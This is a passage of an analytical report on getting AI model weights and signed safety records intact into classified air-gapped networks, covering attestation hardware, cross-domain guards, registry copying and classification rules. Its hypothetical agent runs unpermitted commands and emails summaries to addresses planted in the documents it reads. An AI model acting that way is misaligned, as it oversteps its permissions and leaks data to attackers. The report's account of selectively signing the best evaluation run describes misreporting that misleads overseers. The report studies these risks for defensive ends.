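*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor (GPU). The Intel chip can run a virtual machine whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or change. Before the virtual machine starts, the hardware records a digest of its software. A requester then sends the name of the operation, the inputs and a "challenge", a value that prevents anyone from passing off an old answer as a new one. The software computes digests of the inputs as it loads them, runs the evaluation and computes a digest of the result. The GPU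 provides a signed statement of its configuration. The Intel platform then signs the whole set with a key that the owner can't access.

For an evaluation, PAL\*M binds the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the resulting metric. Dropping the hardest questions or swapping in a better model would change the digest. Large test sets stay on an unprotected disk, where an attacker could change them between the check and their use, so PAL\*M measures each item and its position as the test reads it. It combines these measurements using a hash that gives the same result whatever order the items are read in. A replaced, repeated or misplaced item still changes the combined hash.

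PAL\*M's list of evaluation inputs does not include the system prompt, safety filter or tools, which could make the difference between a failure rate of 1.5% and 11% for the agent. This looks fixable, because developers can write a script to add their own measurements. But Chantasantitam and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions and German-to-English translation, which are much simpler than an agent with access to email.

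The added running time was small in those tests, which used three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each experiment five times. It was 0.13% to 0.50% for the translation test. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 fields, it was 0.93% to 2.46% with the questions in protected memory and 7.69% to 11.24% with the questions on disk. The highest figure is for Llama-3.1-8B, whose run grew from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes. The percentages appear to be shares of the longer time, so the increase over the original run is about 12.6%. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected virtual machine itself, because the comparison runs used one too.

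Frontier models are far larger. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume the weights fit in the GPU's memory, which was 94 gigabytes in their prototype, and leave attesting training across many machines to future work. The results are encouraging for a small model on a contractor's network but don't establish how much overhead the method would add for a model like o3.

The guarantees also depend on the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program that checks security protocols to confirm that an attacker who controls the host computer can't forge the evidence. They assumed that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as intended, and excluded physical attacks and side channels, which leak keys through clues such as timing. Excluding physical attacks is a substantial limitation when a developer tests its own model, because the party whose honesty is in question has physical access to the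 machine.

### A chain from the first weights to the last

Once a contractor has tuned a developer's weights, the agency that receives the result can't use the old digests to find out where the weights came from.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a chain of attestations. Each time someone processes data or trains or alters a model, software in a protected virtual machine records digests of all inputs and outputs and signs the record. The record also contains the digest of each input's attestation. The contractor's attestation would therefore include the digest of the developer's, and if the developer's attestation were later changed, it would no longer match that digest. An append-only log stores the attestations along with known-good digests.

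A verifier first checks the signatures and digests, then checks whether each step ran as expected, and then follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. In the contractor's case, the agency would find that the delivered model descends from agent model 4.1, that the 400-task record is for 4.1, and that the tuned version has no evaluation of its own. The missing evaluation is itself a safety caveat, and without the chain the agency would have to rely on the contractor to mention it.

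Atlas can also reveal a skipped stage, but only if the verifier's expectations include it. Sharif's proposal shows how easily evaluation can be left out. This single-author draft internet standard, which expired in October 2026, described a chain from training data through weights, compression and deployment to each output, but it had no testing stage. Every link in such a chain could verify for a model that nobody had evaluated.

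The evidence for Atlas is preliminary. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it while fine-tuning two small models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results, and measured a training overhead below 8%. They assume that the log's operator and the verifiers can be trusted, and like the PAL\*M team, they exclude physical and side-channel attacks. A large model does most of its computing on GPUs, but Chantasantitam and colleagues note that Atlas leaves that work outside the hardware-attested part of the system. Intel, where Spoczynski and both coauthors worked, offers a command-line version, and an OpenSSF group aims to extend Atlas and connect it to OMS.

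### Checking signatures without a network

A receiver on an air-gapped network can't look up a key or query a log, so everything needed to verify the signature has to be on the network already. Some kinds of signature require more than others.

To check a signature, the receiver needs the signer's public key or, if the signer uses a certificate, the certificate of the authority that issued it. Both are small files that seldom change. But if a thief copies a long-lived key, the isolated network will accept the thief's signatures until someone brings in notice of the theft.

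A Sigstore signature takes more to verify, because its certificate is valid only long enough to sign a model and will have expired before a courier arrives with the disk. The receiver must therefore establish that the signing took place while the certificate was still valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer can store the certificate and a proof of the log entry with the model, so that people can check the signature at any later time. The receiver also needs the public keys of the certificate authority and the log, a trustworthy record of the signing time, and the exact identity it expects the signer to have, since otherwise a valid signature from any account holder would pass.

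GitHub's *Verify attestations offline* lists what is needed to check GitHub attestations, which use Sigstore, on an offline machine: the checking tool, the signed file, the signature bundle and a "trusted root" file that contains the keys. A GitHub command produces the trusted root file on a connected machine.

The copied keys can then go out of date. GitHub's trusted root file has no expiry date, and anything signed before the file was generated will continue to verify. Newer signatures will verify until Sigstore changes its keys, typically a few times a year. If Sigstore revokes a key in the meantime, the isolated network won't receive the revocation. Red Hat's *Verifying signed artifacts in an offline environment* tells administrators to copy the archive of trusted keys across again after every change of keys or certificates. The procedure is written for an offline machine that can reach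 the same registry of software images as the signing environment. On a truly air-gapped network, someone would have to copy the registry across too.

Expiry dates can force staff to refresh trusted keys and files. The Update Framework, a system for distributing both, uses expiry dates, as Petrov (2026) explains in a guide to running it with Sigstore. The framework's root file lists the trusted keys, how many signatures each kind of document needs and when the documents expire. The expiry period has to suit the courier's delivery schedule. If keys expire weekly but the disk arrives monthly, staff will see warnings three weeks out of four and learn to ignore them.

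The keys also have to arrive safely. Red Hat's administrators compare the archive's checksum with one from the signing environment and stop if the two don't match. This helps only if the signing environment's checksum arrives by a different route, because an attacker who can replace the model, the keys and the checksum on one disk can make them all match.

Hardware evidence gives the recipient more to verify. The PAL\*M prototype used an online NVIDIA service to check the GPU's statement, and the verifier also needs reference values from Intel and NVIDIA. An air-gapped agency would probably have someone on the low side check the evidence and sign the result, so the agency would have to trust one more party.

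Sigstore recommends that signers watch the log for signatures they didn't make, and a company that finds one can warn others. People on the isolated network have proof that a signature is in the log, but they won't get the warning until the next delivery.

### What a valid signature leaves open

If every check passes, the receiver knows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact statement about these exact weights. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the quality of training and data. A signature also would not make the warning that the agent "may occasionally exceed its instructions" any less vague.

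CoSAI treats a signed statement as a claim by a named party. The receiver decides whether to trust that party, and trusts it less if a claim turns out to be false. This gives developers a reason to be careful, but only if somebody discovers the false claims. On a classified network, the people best placed to notice a false claim may be unable to tell anyone outside. The threat of losing trust is therefore weaker there, although readers on such a network depend most on the signed statement.

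Omission is harder to detect than a false statement. Suppose the agent's true failure rate with the filter on is 3%, or an average of 12 failures in 400 tasks, and the developer runs the test ten times but signs only the best result. If the tasks and runs are independent, there is a 59% chance that the best run has seven or fewer failures, a rate of at most 1.75%. Every word of the signed record could be accurate, and its digest, signature and timestamp would all verify. Attested hardware would not help, because all ten runs would produce genuine evidence and the developer could discard the evidence from nine of them.

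### A signed index of required records

To keep all of a model's signed statements in a single file, the OpenSSF working group first proposed putting each one on its own line. Maruseac pointed out that "somebody could just delete a line". The remaining lines would still have valid signatures, and a reader could not tell that one had been removed.

A signed index is a partial remedy. It is a short document that names the weights by digest and lists every record that should accompany them, each with its version and its own digest. For the agent, an index and the results of checking it on arrival might look like this, again with invented entries:

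| Required record | Entry in the index | Found on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Version 2, digest | Digest matches |
| 400-task evaluation | Version 1, digest | Digest matches |
| Logs of the 50 failures | Version 1, digest; held by the security officer | Officer confirms the digest |
| Red-team report | Version 3, digest | Missing |
| Outside evaluation | Not done | Nothing to look for |

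The receiving office knows from the index that a red-team report exists, which version to ask for and how to recognise it. If version 2 arrived instead, its digest wouldn't match. Without the index, this delivery would have passed, because the weights and every record that came with them verify. The entry "not done" also lets the office distinguish a test that nobody ran from a report that went missing.

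The index can be left behind like any other file, so the receiving office needs a rule against installing a model without one. Under CoSAI's guidance, such a rule would belong in the deployment policy, which receivers apply before they accept a model. Putting the index inside the signed folder would also work, but the folder would then need a new signature for every new record. An expiry date on the index guards against accepting a set of records that is complete and consistent but a year old.

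Who decides what the index must contain matters more than its format, because a developer that wants to hide a bad result can also leave it out of the index. The receiving agency should therefore set the required categories in advance, such as an evaluation of each configuration it intends to use, the red-team report and a list of what nobody tested. The developer then has to supply each item or sign a statement that it doesn't exist. A false statement is a clearer breach than leaving the item out. The agency could also require two signatures, one from the developer and one from an outside tester who has seen the full set of results. The Update Framework already supports signature thresholds like this.

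To reveal repeated runs, the developer could register each run in an append-only log, with a serial number, before it starts. If the index lists only run 7 and the log has entries for runs 1 to 10, the agency can ask about the other nine. The developer could still rehearse on an unregistered machine, but it would have to do so deliberately, and the people who ran the rehearsals would know.

An index reveals information even to readers who can't open the records. A title such as "Failures on intercepted Persian messages" may itself be classified, so an index for the low side would need neutral labels. A digest can also reveal a record's contents. If the record is short and predictable, such as a form with one unknown number, an outsider can compute the digest for every possible number until one matches. Adding a long random value to the record before computing its digest prevents this.

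## What happens to weights and documents at a cross-domain guard?

A record can go missing at the guard between the developer's network and the classified one. The signed index for agent model 4.1 can reveal the loss but can't prevent it. The delivery consists of the weights, a PDF system card, the evaluation logs and the signature files, and a guard is likely to treat each differently.

The detailed US rules for guards are not public. They are part of Raise the Bar, a National Security Agency programme that covers all guards protecting US classified information and all guards sold for export. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* outlines the programme and refers readers to Intelink, a restricted government network, for the standards. According to Adam's (2024) Pentagon slides, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, the agency updates the requirements every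 year.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, and from Australian and New Zealand government manuals. Each agency picks controls from the catalogue and specifies details such as the permitted formats, so the catalogue describes what a guard can do rather than how any particular guard works.

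### How a guard inspects a file

A guard blocks everything by default. It passes only data that conforms to rules set in advance, according to a primer from the Australian Signals Directorate (2019), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

The guard first checks that the sender is authorised. It decrypts files and unpacks archives, so the files inside get the same checks as any others. Under the gateway rules of the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), it blocks any file it can't inspect.

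Next, the guard identifies the file's type from its contents, because a file name can be wrong, and checks the type against a list of permitted formats. It checks structured data against a schema, which defines exactly what each field can contain. A schema might allow only digits in one field and at most 200 characters in another. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the manual from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, requires classified networks to block any data that fails validation.

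Several antivirus programs then scan the file. The Australian rules have the guard run executable files in a sealed test environment, while the New Zealand rules keep executables out of classified networks. The guard also searches for keywords and security markings, mainly to stop secrets from leaving.

For complex documents, the guard may read the content into a simple internal format and write a new file from that. NIST considers this one of the most effective ways to stop malicious content, since the new file leaves out anything the internal format can't represent.

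People review the files the software can't decide on. In New Zealand, the reviewer of a suspicious file must be a trusted person other than its originator. The Australian primer warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and get worse at it as the material gets longer or arrives more often. Finally, the guard logs its actions and releases the file.

If a filter finds a problem, the NIST catalogue lets an agency choose whether to block, strip, modify or quarantine the data. Stripping safety caveats is more dangerous than blocking the red-team report that contains them, because the stripped report still looks complete, whereas anyone with the index can see that a blocked report is missing. The guard's log should record the removal, but the analyst who reads the report will probably never see that log.

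### One-way links and disks

Many guards include a data diode, a hardware device that lets data flow in only one direction. Route Fifty's *Security compliance and collaboration* (2020) points out that a diode alone is not a guard, because it doesn't check the data it passes. The Australian rules require separate upward and downward paths at the secret and top secret levels, each with its own checks.

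A diode pointing towards the high side protects secrets well, but it also prevents the receiving computer from replying. The developer's computer gets no confirmation that the logs arrived, and the classified network can't automatically request them again. Somebody has to notice that logs are missing and contact the sender another way.

Where networks have no link between them, people carry data across on disks or drives. On SIPRNet, the US military's secret network, writing to removable media is disabled by default, according to the Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*. A Pentagon security checklist still included the restriction in June 2026, but allowed exceptions approved by a local authorising official (STIG Viewer, *Classified Reproduction*, 2026). One Pentagon office's form, WHS's *Request for Data Transfer/Removable Media Approval*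 (2011), requires signatures from the requester, a supervisor and the staff responsible for data transfers.

Contractors appoint data transfer agents to move files across security boundaries. DCSA, the agency that oversees contractors' classified systems, provides a template for authorizing them, the *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020). On the form, the agent confirms that they have attended training, and a security manager certifies that the agent knows the relevant classification guides. For transfers to a lower level, the form lists plain text, HTML and three image formats but not PDF, though companies can adapt the template.

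The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) require staff to scan manual imports for malicious and active content and quarantine anything that fails. Ideally, the transfer log records who authorised the transfer and what moved, where, when, why and how. The log could include all of these details, with the contents listed as "one drive, agent model 4.1", even if the drive had no red-team report on it.

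Automated links are replacing some manual transfers. In June 2025 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, announced a cloud guard between its unclassified and secret environments for building software. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, describes burning CDs by hand as the older method. The announcement doesn't mention AI models.

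### The weights

If agent model 4.1 has 400 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, its weights take up 800 gigabytes. NIST gives maximum file length as an example of what a filter can check, and according to the Australian primer, a guard should react when traffic exceeds set volumes. A guard configured for reports and messages could therefore stop the weights because of their size alone.

A filter can check how the files are built. Safetensors, a common format for weights, starts with a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of numbers that follows. The filter can confirm that the header matches the file and that the file has no room for anything else. Some older formats can contain code that runs when somebody loads the model, which the New Zealand rule on executables would exclude. But even checking all 400 billion numbers would not show whether the agent will exceed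 its instructions.

Rebuilding the weights would do more harm than good. Rounding the numbers could change the model's behaviour. Even reordering only the header would change the file's digest, so the attestations would no longer match it. It is safer to leave the file unchanged and compare its digest with one that arrived separately, a check that GCSB recommends for files in general.

The Australian and New Zealand filtering rules take most of their examples from office documents, images and email, so weights would probably need special permission. GCSB recommends a process for such exceptions. The weights would then likely travel on an encrypted drive or a dedicated link, while the documents go through the ordinary guard. This is an inference from the rules, since public accounts of actual deliveries don't describe the route in enough detail. If it is right, the weights, which nobody can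 read, are more likely to arrive unchanged than the documents.

### The system card, the logs and the signatures

PDF is a common permitted format, but the Australian and New Zealand manuals both give converting a PDF to plain text as an example of making a document safe. This would keep the system card's words but remove its charts. The table of failure rates might lose its columns, leaving "1.5%" and "11%" on one line with nothing to show which configuration each belongs to.

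The guard can remove the addresses from links. If the developer attached the system prompt to the PDF, the guard may extract it and process it separately, as the Australian primer recommends for embedded files. The prompt could then arrive with nothing to show what it belongs to, or not arrive at all. Filters may also delete document properties such as the author, date and version. If the developer recorded the weights' digest only in those properties, deleting them would break the connection between the card and the model.

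Spreadsheets have a similar problem. The manuals suggest converting them to comma-separated values, a plain format that holds one table per file and no comments. A workbook with one sheet for results and another headed "Not tested" must become two files, or the "Not tested" sheet is lost.

A guard can also use a less destructive conversion, such as rebuilding a PDF as a cleaner PDF. The Australian Signals Directorate says conversion should keep the business information while changing the underlying data and metadata. Rebuilding the PDF probably does preserve the information on most pages of a system card.

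Even a perfect conversion changes the digest, which breaks the signature on the card or on the whole signed folder. The engineer on the high side can't tell from the failed check whether a guard cleaned the card or an attacker edited it. GCSB recommends that a filter verify any signature before it lets the content through, so the guard may have confirmed that the original was genuine, but the engineer has only the converted copy.

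A guard is more likely to hold back evaluation logs than to change them. The logs of the agent's 50 failures contain commands that it ran without permission, and red-team logs may contain malicious code that a tester asked the model to write. Antivirus programs and keyword filters look for this sort of material. A reviewer who did not run the test then has to read long transcripts and decide whether a command is evidence or a threat, so the most informative logs may well be held longest.

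Signature files are small, but a filter may not recognise them. An in-toto attestation usually travels in an envelope that encodes the statement as letters, digits and a few symbols. NIST's control on encrypted data also covers encoded data that filters don't recognise, and blocking is one response it permits. A guard may therefore need a rule for decoding attestations before it can pass any.

Some readers can avoid these problems by looking at the original. An "access" solution shows a low-side computer on a high-side user's screen. It sends keystrokes and mouse movements down and a picture up, without transferring any files. Adam says this is the most widely deployed kind of cross-domain solution. An analyst could use it to read the developer's PDF with its tables and links intact. But it needs a connection, so it doesn't work across an air gap. The analyst also must not type a classified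 question into the low-side search box.

### Copying a model between registries

Attestations can also go missing before the delivery reaches the guard. Many organisations store software, and increasingly models, in registries, which are servers that identify each item by its digest. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) maintains the common standards for these registries.

In an OCI registry, a model has a manifest that lists the digests of its parts. A signature or attestation is normally a separate object with its own manifest, which identifies the model as its "subject". The link goes only from the attestation to the model, so a program that starts at the model and copies everything its manifest lists will copy all the weights and none of the attestations. The copy is still complete by the registry's rules, and its digest is correct.

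To find the attestations, a program has to ask the registry which other objects name this model as their subject. OCI added a standard way to do so in version 1.1 of its specifications. The common tools differ in whether they use it:

- ORAS, a general tool for moving objects between registries, copies only the named object by default. A recursive option adds the objects that refer to it.
- Cosign, Sigstore's tool for signing the contents of registries, has a copy command designed to take signatures and attestations along.
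- Zarf packs software for air-gapped networks from a list of what to include. Its command for finding software images can also look for Cosign signatures and attestations, but the person preparing the package has to keep them on the list.

Older versions of Cosign gave each signature a name based on the digest of the signed object, but newer versions use the OCI subject link. A copying script written for the old names can miss a signature stored the new way, so an office should test its script whenever it updates its tools.

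Signing the Zarf package doesn't solve the problem, because the signature covers only the package's contents. An operator can detect missing objects by listing those that refer to the model in the source and destination registries, then comparing the lists. This takes a few minutes, but someone must make the source list on the low side before the package leaves, because the isolated network can't query the original registry.

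Repackaging can also separate a model from its attestations. If a contractor compresses the same weights differently for transport, the model gets a new manifest with a new digest, so a search for attestations about the new manifest finds nothing. An attestation that lists the digests of the unpacked weights files still applies, but the contractor has to link it to the new package.

### Records that pass through filters unchanged

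The simplest way to protect a safety caveat from conversion is to write it in a format that doesn't need converting. GCSB notes that some formats, such as XML, gain nothing from conversion, and recommends checking XML against a strict schema instead. The 400-task record suits this kind of check because the number of trials is a whole number, the number of failures can't exceed it, the date has a fixed form, and the filter is either on or off.

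A guard that parses and rewrites even simple records could change a space or the order of two fields, which would break a signature. The schema should therefore specify a canonical form, with only one correct way to write each record. If the developer and the guard both follow it, the guard's output matches the original byte for byte and the developer's signature still verifies.

Strict filtering limits what a record can contain. NIST's examples include limiting text fields to letters and digits and prohibiting special characters. If only Latin letters are permitted, evaluators could record that the model invents place names in Persian summaries but could not include the Persian sentence that triggered the failure. Longer explanations and examples would still have to be sent as documents.

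A new schema also requires work on the guard. Adam advises Pentagon programmes that they can usually use an existing guard, sometimes with new rules or schemas. A modified guard needs testing in a certified laboratory, and rule sets have their own category of test. Building a new guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. One stable schema for all developers would therefore be much cheaper than a separate one for each company, and its designers should get the fields right before the first test.

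Research on document formats may narrow the gap between records and reports. DARPA's *Safe Documents*, a US military research programme, works on simpler subsets of existing formats and on trustworthy software to convert documents into them. If a developer wrote the system card in such a subset, the guard would have less to remove, though its operators would still have to approve the subset.

### A guard that signs its copy

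Where the guard must rebuild a document, it could issue a signed statement connecting the copy with the original. For the system card, the statement might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | System card version 2, PDF, with digest; developer's signature verified |
| Released copy | Plain text, with new digest |
| Removed | 9 charts, 14 link addresses, document properties |
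| Held for review | 1 attached file: system prompt version 7 |
| Conversion | Rule set 31, 12 May 2026 |

Once the guard's signature is shown to be valid and the new digest matches, the engineer knows that the guard received a genuine card, that nine charts are missing and that the system prompt is still with a reviewer. The statement doesn't prove that the conversion kept the meaning, so a person should compare the important tables with the original at least once for each new set of conversion rules.

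The closest existing practice to a signed record of what a filter changed applies to exports. The Australian Signals Directorate requires a trustworthy source to review, authorise and digitally sign data before it leaves secret and top secret systems. The September 2026 edition of its guidelines defines trustworthy sources as people and systems that the organisation's chief information security officer has authorised, so software can provide the signature. But the signature shows only that the data was approved for release, not what a filter changed, and the guidelines have no matching requirement for imports.

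Under NIST's auditing control, guards record filtering actions and results for each message, partly so that staff can find out why content changed. Much of the information for the table would therefore already exist, and the new step would be to send it to the reader.

That step would give the guard a signing key that attackers would want, and it would add software that has to be tested and can fail. The Australian primer recommends keeping guards as simple as possible for this reason. A separate signing service next to the guard would keep the guard simpler, but the receiving office would then have to trust that service too. When files leave a classified network, a list of removed items can itself reveal too much, so the low side may get only a statement that the guard removed something.

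An office usually can't make such a change alone. Under its cross-domain policy, the DoD (2015) requires a designated official to accept the risk of each cross-domain connection on behalf of the whole department, in addition to the system's ordinary authorisation.

### Could a NATO security label carry a safety caveat?

Guards already rely on one kind of attached metadata, the security label, for which NATO has two standards. STANAG 4774 defines how to write a confidentiality label in XML, with fields for the security policy, the classification and categories such as the countries that may receive the data. STANAG 4778 defines how to bind metadata, such as this label, to a data object. The metadata can be inside the file, in a wrapper that also contains the file, or in a separate file that points to the data. A digital signature can protect the binding.

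A guard compares a file's label with its destination, so it would stop a file labelled top secret from reaching a secret network. NIST tells organisations that rely on metadata in this way to consider whether the values are accurate, whether anyone could have altered them, and how strongly they are bound to the data. The same questions apply to a safety caveat.

The confidentiality label is a poor place for a safety caveat. The label exists to control who may read the data, and its permitted values come from a security policy that many organisations share. Adding "11% failure rate with tools on and filter off" would require them all to update their policies, and would mix a fact about the model's behaviour with the handling restrictions that security staff already call caveats. The label's categories can include purely informative ones, so a security authority could in principle define a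 value such as "AI safety record exists".

STANAG 4778 is more promising because its binding method also works for metadata other than confidentiality labels. The developer could bind the weights to an ordinary confidentiality label and to a reference to the safety record that includes the record's digest. A signature over the binding would then reveal any attempt to swap the record. Since the weights should cross the boundary unchanged, the binding should survive better than one attached to a PDF.

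The guard filters metadata as well as data, so it may still remove an unfamiliar reference unless its rules allow it. The receiving software must also be able to interpret the reference, so NATO members would need to agree on a metadata type for safety records, as they would on claim types for attestations. Without that agreement, every program on the network could ignore the reference even if it arrived intact.

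### Holding the weights until the records arrive

An import rule can prevent an office from installing the weights days before it receives the system card, which none of these measures does. Under the rule, the office keeps the weights in quarantine until every record listed in the signed index has arrived or is marked there as nonexistent.

The Australian guidelines already provide for quarantine when a security check fails. The import rule would also require it when a delivery is incomplete. Agent model 4.1's weights would therefore be quarantined because its red-team report is missing.

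The rule depends on the guard's signed statements, because a rebuilt system card will never match the digest in the index. An office that required exact matches would hold every delivery that included a converted PDF, and its staff would soon get used to overriding the check. A signed conversion statement links the original digest to the new one, so the software can accept the copy. The software should also show the list of removed parts to the person who approves the installation, because an accepted card is useless if it has lost its only table of failure rates.

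The main drawback is delay. If a reviewer holds a log for three weeks, the weights are delayed for three weeks too, even if they fix a dangerous fault in the version already running. Sending the documents first would help, since they usually need more review than the weights. The office will also need storage for 800 gigabytes of weights that nobody can use yet.

A waiver is better than an informal exception. A named official could release the weights early by signing a statement such as "Installed on 20 May without red-team report version 3; report due by 10 June." The statement would go into the index as a safety caveat that users of the model can read, and the software could withdraw the model if the report missed the deadline. If an office signs a waiver for every delivery, there is a problem with its guard or its supplier, and the waivers would help staff identify which.

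Someone also has to design the weights and records as a single delivery. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats cross-domain security as managing whole data flows rather than placing one appliance between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the centre is phasing out its older import and export patterns in favour of end-to-end designs. A designer following that approach could define the required flow as "a model with its safety records", so that delivering the weights alone would count as a failed transfer.

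## What can a classified network tell the model's developer?

Suppose agent model 4.1 arrives with all its records and an intelligence unit installs it. The developer never tested tools with the filter on, so the unit does. It gives the agent 400 tasks based on real intelligence reports, and the agent exceeds its instructions in 30 of them, or 7.5% (95% interval: 5.3% to 10.5%). In most of these failures, the agent emails its summary to an address it found in the report it was reading. The unit can disconnect the email tool. The developer is better placed to fix the model but doesn't know about the result.

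Before the unit's result can leave the classified network, an official has to decide that every part of it is safe for readers without clearances. The official's incentives favor withholding it, because releasing a secret by mistake can end a career, while the harm from withholding a report falls mostly on people the official will never meet.

### When a model's weakness is a secret

Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets out the general US rules for classification. Officials may classify information if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and it falls into one of several listed categories. One category covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that relate to national security. An AI agent's tendency to email strangers, a nuisance in an ordinary office, is a vulnerability on an intelligence network because a foreign service could plant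 an address in a document for the agent to email.

A model's failures can also reveal what an agency is trying to do. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites reporting by The New York Times that NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally. According to current and former officials, the agency uses it to test the defences of US military networks and evaluates how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A list of the model's failures in that work would reveal NSA's targets.

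A combination of harmless, unclassified facts can be classified, which the order calls classification by compilation. This applies if the combination reveals a connection that the separate facts do not, and that connection meets the standard for classification. A unit might be free to say separately that it uses agent model 4.1, that it reads reports in Persian, or that some agents send email to addresses they find in documents. Iran's intelligence service would learn how to attack the unit from a single page with all three facts.

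Compilation, in which unclassified details can become classified when combined, makes a good safety caveat harder to release than a vague one. A record needs the exact version, configuration, type of task and date to be usable, but each detail adds another connection that could be classified. A reviewer who removes these details one at a time is left with a warning that the agent may occasionally exceed its instructions.

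The same order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal errors or avoid embarrassment. This protection is weak here because a serious fault in an agency's AI system is often both embarrassing and a real vulnerability.

### Directive 505 and the test log

Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds a rule about what US intelligence agencies' models produce. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Section D.7 requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a model has "the reasonable potential to reveal or recreate classified data" that it has been exposed to.

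If it doesn't, staff classify its outputs as they would comparable material produced without AI. If it does, every output takes the highest classification and the most restrictive control markings of any data the model has been exposed to. Staff may choose different markings if established classification guidance supports them.

To see what this does to a test log, suppose the unit has connected the agent to an archive of past reports, some of them top secret, and the chief AI officer has decided that the agent could reveal them. The test tasks themselves use only secret reports. One failure might then produce these entries, all invented:

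| Log entry | Content | Likely marking |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One secret report | Secret, with the report's own controls |
| Model's output | The summary, and the command that emailed it | Top secret, with the strictest controls in the archive |
| Reviewer's note | "Sent to an address in paragraph 3" | Depends on what the note reveals about the report |
| Configuration | Digest of the weights; filter on; email connected | Unclassified when the developer supplied it, but may now reveal what the agency runs |
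| Count | 30 failures in 400 tasks | Possibly unclassified on its own |

The model's output has a higher marking than the report it summarises. If the archive includes reports from two tightly controlled programmes, a reader may need access to both to read the output, even though this failure involved neither. The developer's engineer might hold a secret clearance and still be unable to read the one entry that shows what the agent did.

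To save time, a unit might ask the model to write a short, harmless summary of the 30 failures for the developer. That summary is also a model output, so under the rule it starts at top secret. A person who writes the summary by hand avoids this rule but must still follow the markings on the source material.

The directive does not define "exposed". The word could cover only the data a model was trained on or can still retrieve, or it could cover everything the model has ever processed, in which case a single top secret document would raise the marking of every later answer. Processing a prompt does not change a model's weights, which supports the narrower reading, but a cautious officer could choose the broader one.

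The agency can avoid much of the difficulty by installing the same weights on a separate machine without the archive and repeating the test with invented reports. If the failure recurs, the agency has a log of it that contains no real intelligence, and the chief AI officer has good grounds to treat the outputs like ordinary test data. Reviewers must still decide whether the weakness itself is classified. The method also fails if only real reports trigger the failure.

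Classification guidance written before the test would also help. It could specify, for example, that failure counts and commercial tool names are unclassified if they appear without the unit, mission or source material. Reviewers could then apply a rule instead of judging each log afresh.

Directive 505 covers only the intelligence community, and it exempts tests of commercial products for purchasing decisions if the product is not otherwise used in operations. Military units outside that community follow their own classification guides. The Atomic Energy Act also constrains Los Alamos, because it protects nuclear weapon design information as soon as someone produces it, even if no official has decided to classify it.

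### What developers can see of their own models

A developer may be able to notice the 30 failures without a report from the unit, depending on what the agency means by "access" to a model. According to Defense One, the term may cover a service the company controls, a copy inside a government environment, or access for security testing of classified networks.

Anthropic described the second arrangement in court in March 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. The government had argued that the company might disable or alter its model during military operations. Anthropic replied that once Claude is running on an air-gapped government system operated by a contractor, the company can't see what users type, change the model or switch it off. A developer in that position learns about failures only if somebody tells it. The reply helped Anthropic's case, so it isn't neutral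 evidence, but these limits are what one would expect of an air gap.

A company has more control over a model it provides as a service than over a local copy held by an agency. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls. This suggests that those users depended on an outside connection or permission, although an agency with a local copy could also have followed an order to stop using it.

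OpenAI's cloud arrangement with the Pentagon seems to be somewhere between the two. The company has said that running its own safeguards there lets it verify independently that the department respects its red lines, so some of its cleared employees can presumably see at least part of what the safeguards detect. But a filter built to detect domestic surveillance, which breaches a use restriction, would not detect a place name the model had invented in an otherwise permitted summary. Whatever the employees see on a classified network also remains subject to that network's rules when they return to the office.

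None of these statements specifies which logs a developer may keep, or whether it can take even a daily count of blocked requests out of the classified environment. The developer would learn little about any one failure from a count, but a jump from 10 blocked requests a day to 200 after an update would at least give it a reason to ask questions.

### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

Government testers can act as intermediaries between classified networks and developers, since they are cleared to see classified results and already have agreements with developers. The main civilian body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover evaluations before and after deployment and support tests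 in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models but did not provide for public transparency.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what the models can do. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes.

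This could work well for the email fault. The intelligence unit could tell a cleared member of the taskforce, CAISI could reproduce the failure on its own copy, and the developer could receive the result under an existing agreement. NIST says the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. However, its announcement doesn't specify what a developer receives after a classified test, or whether the taskforce handles faults that users find months after deployment, so this route is inferred from the existing arrangements.

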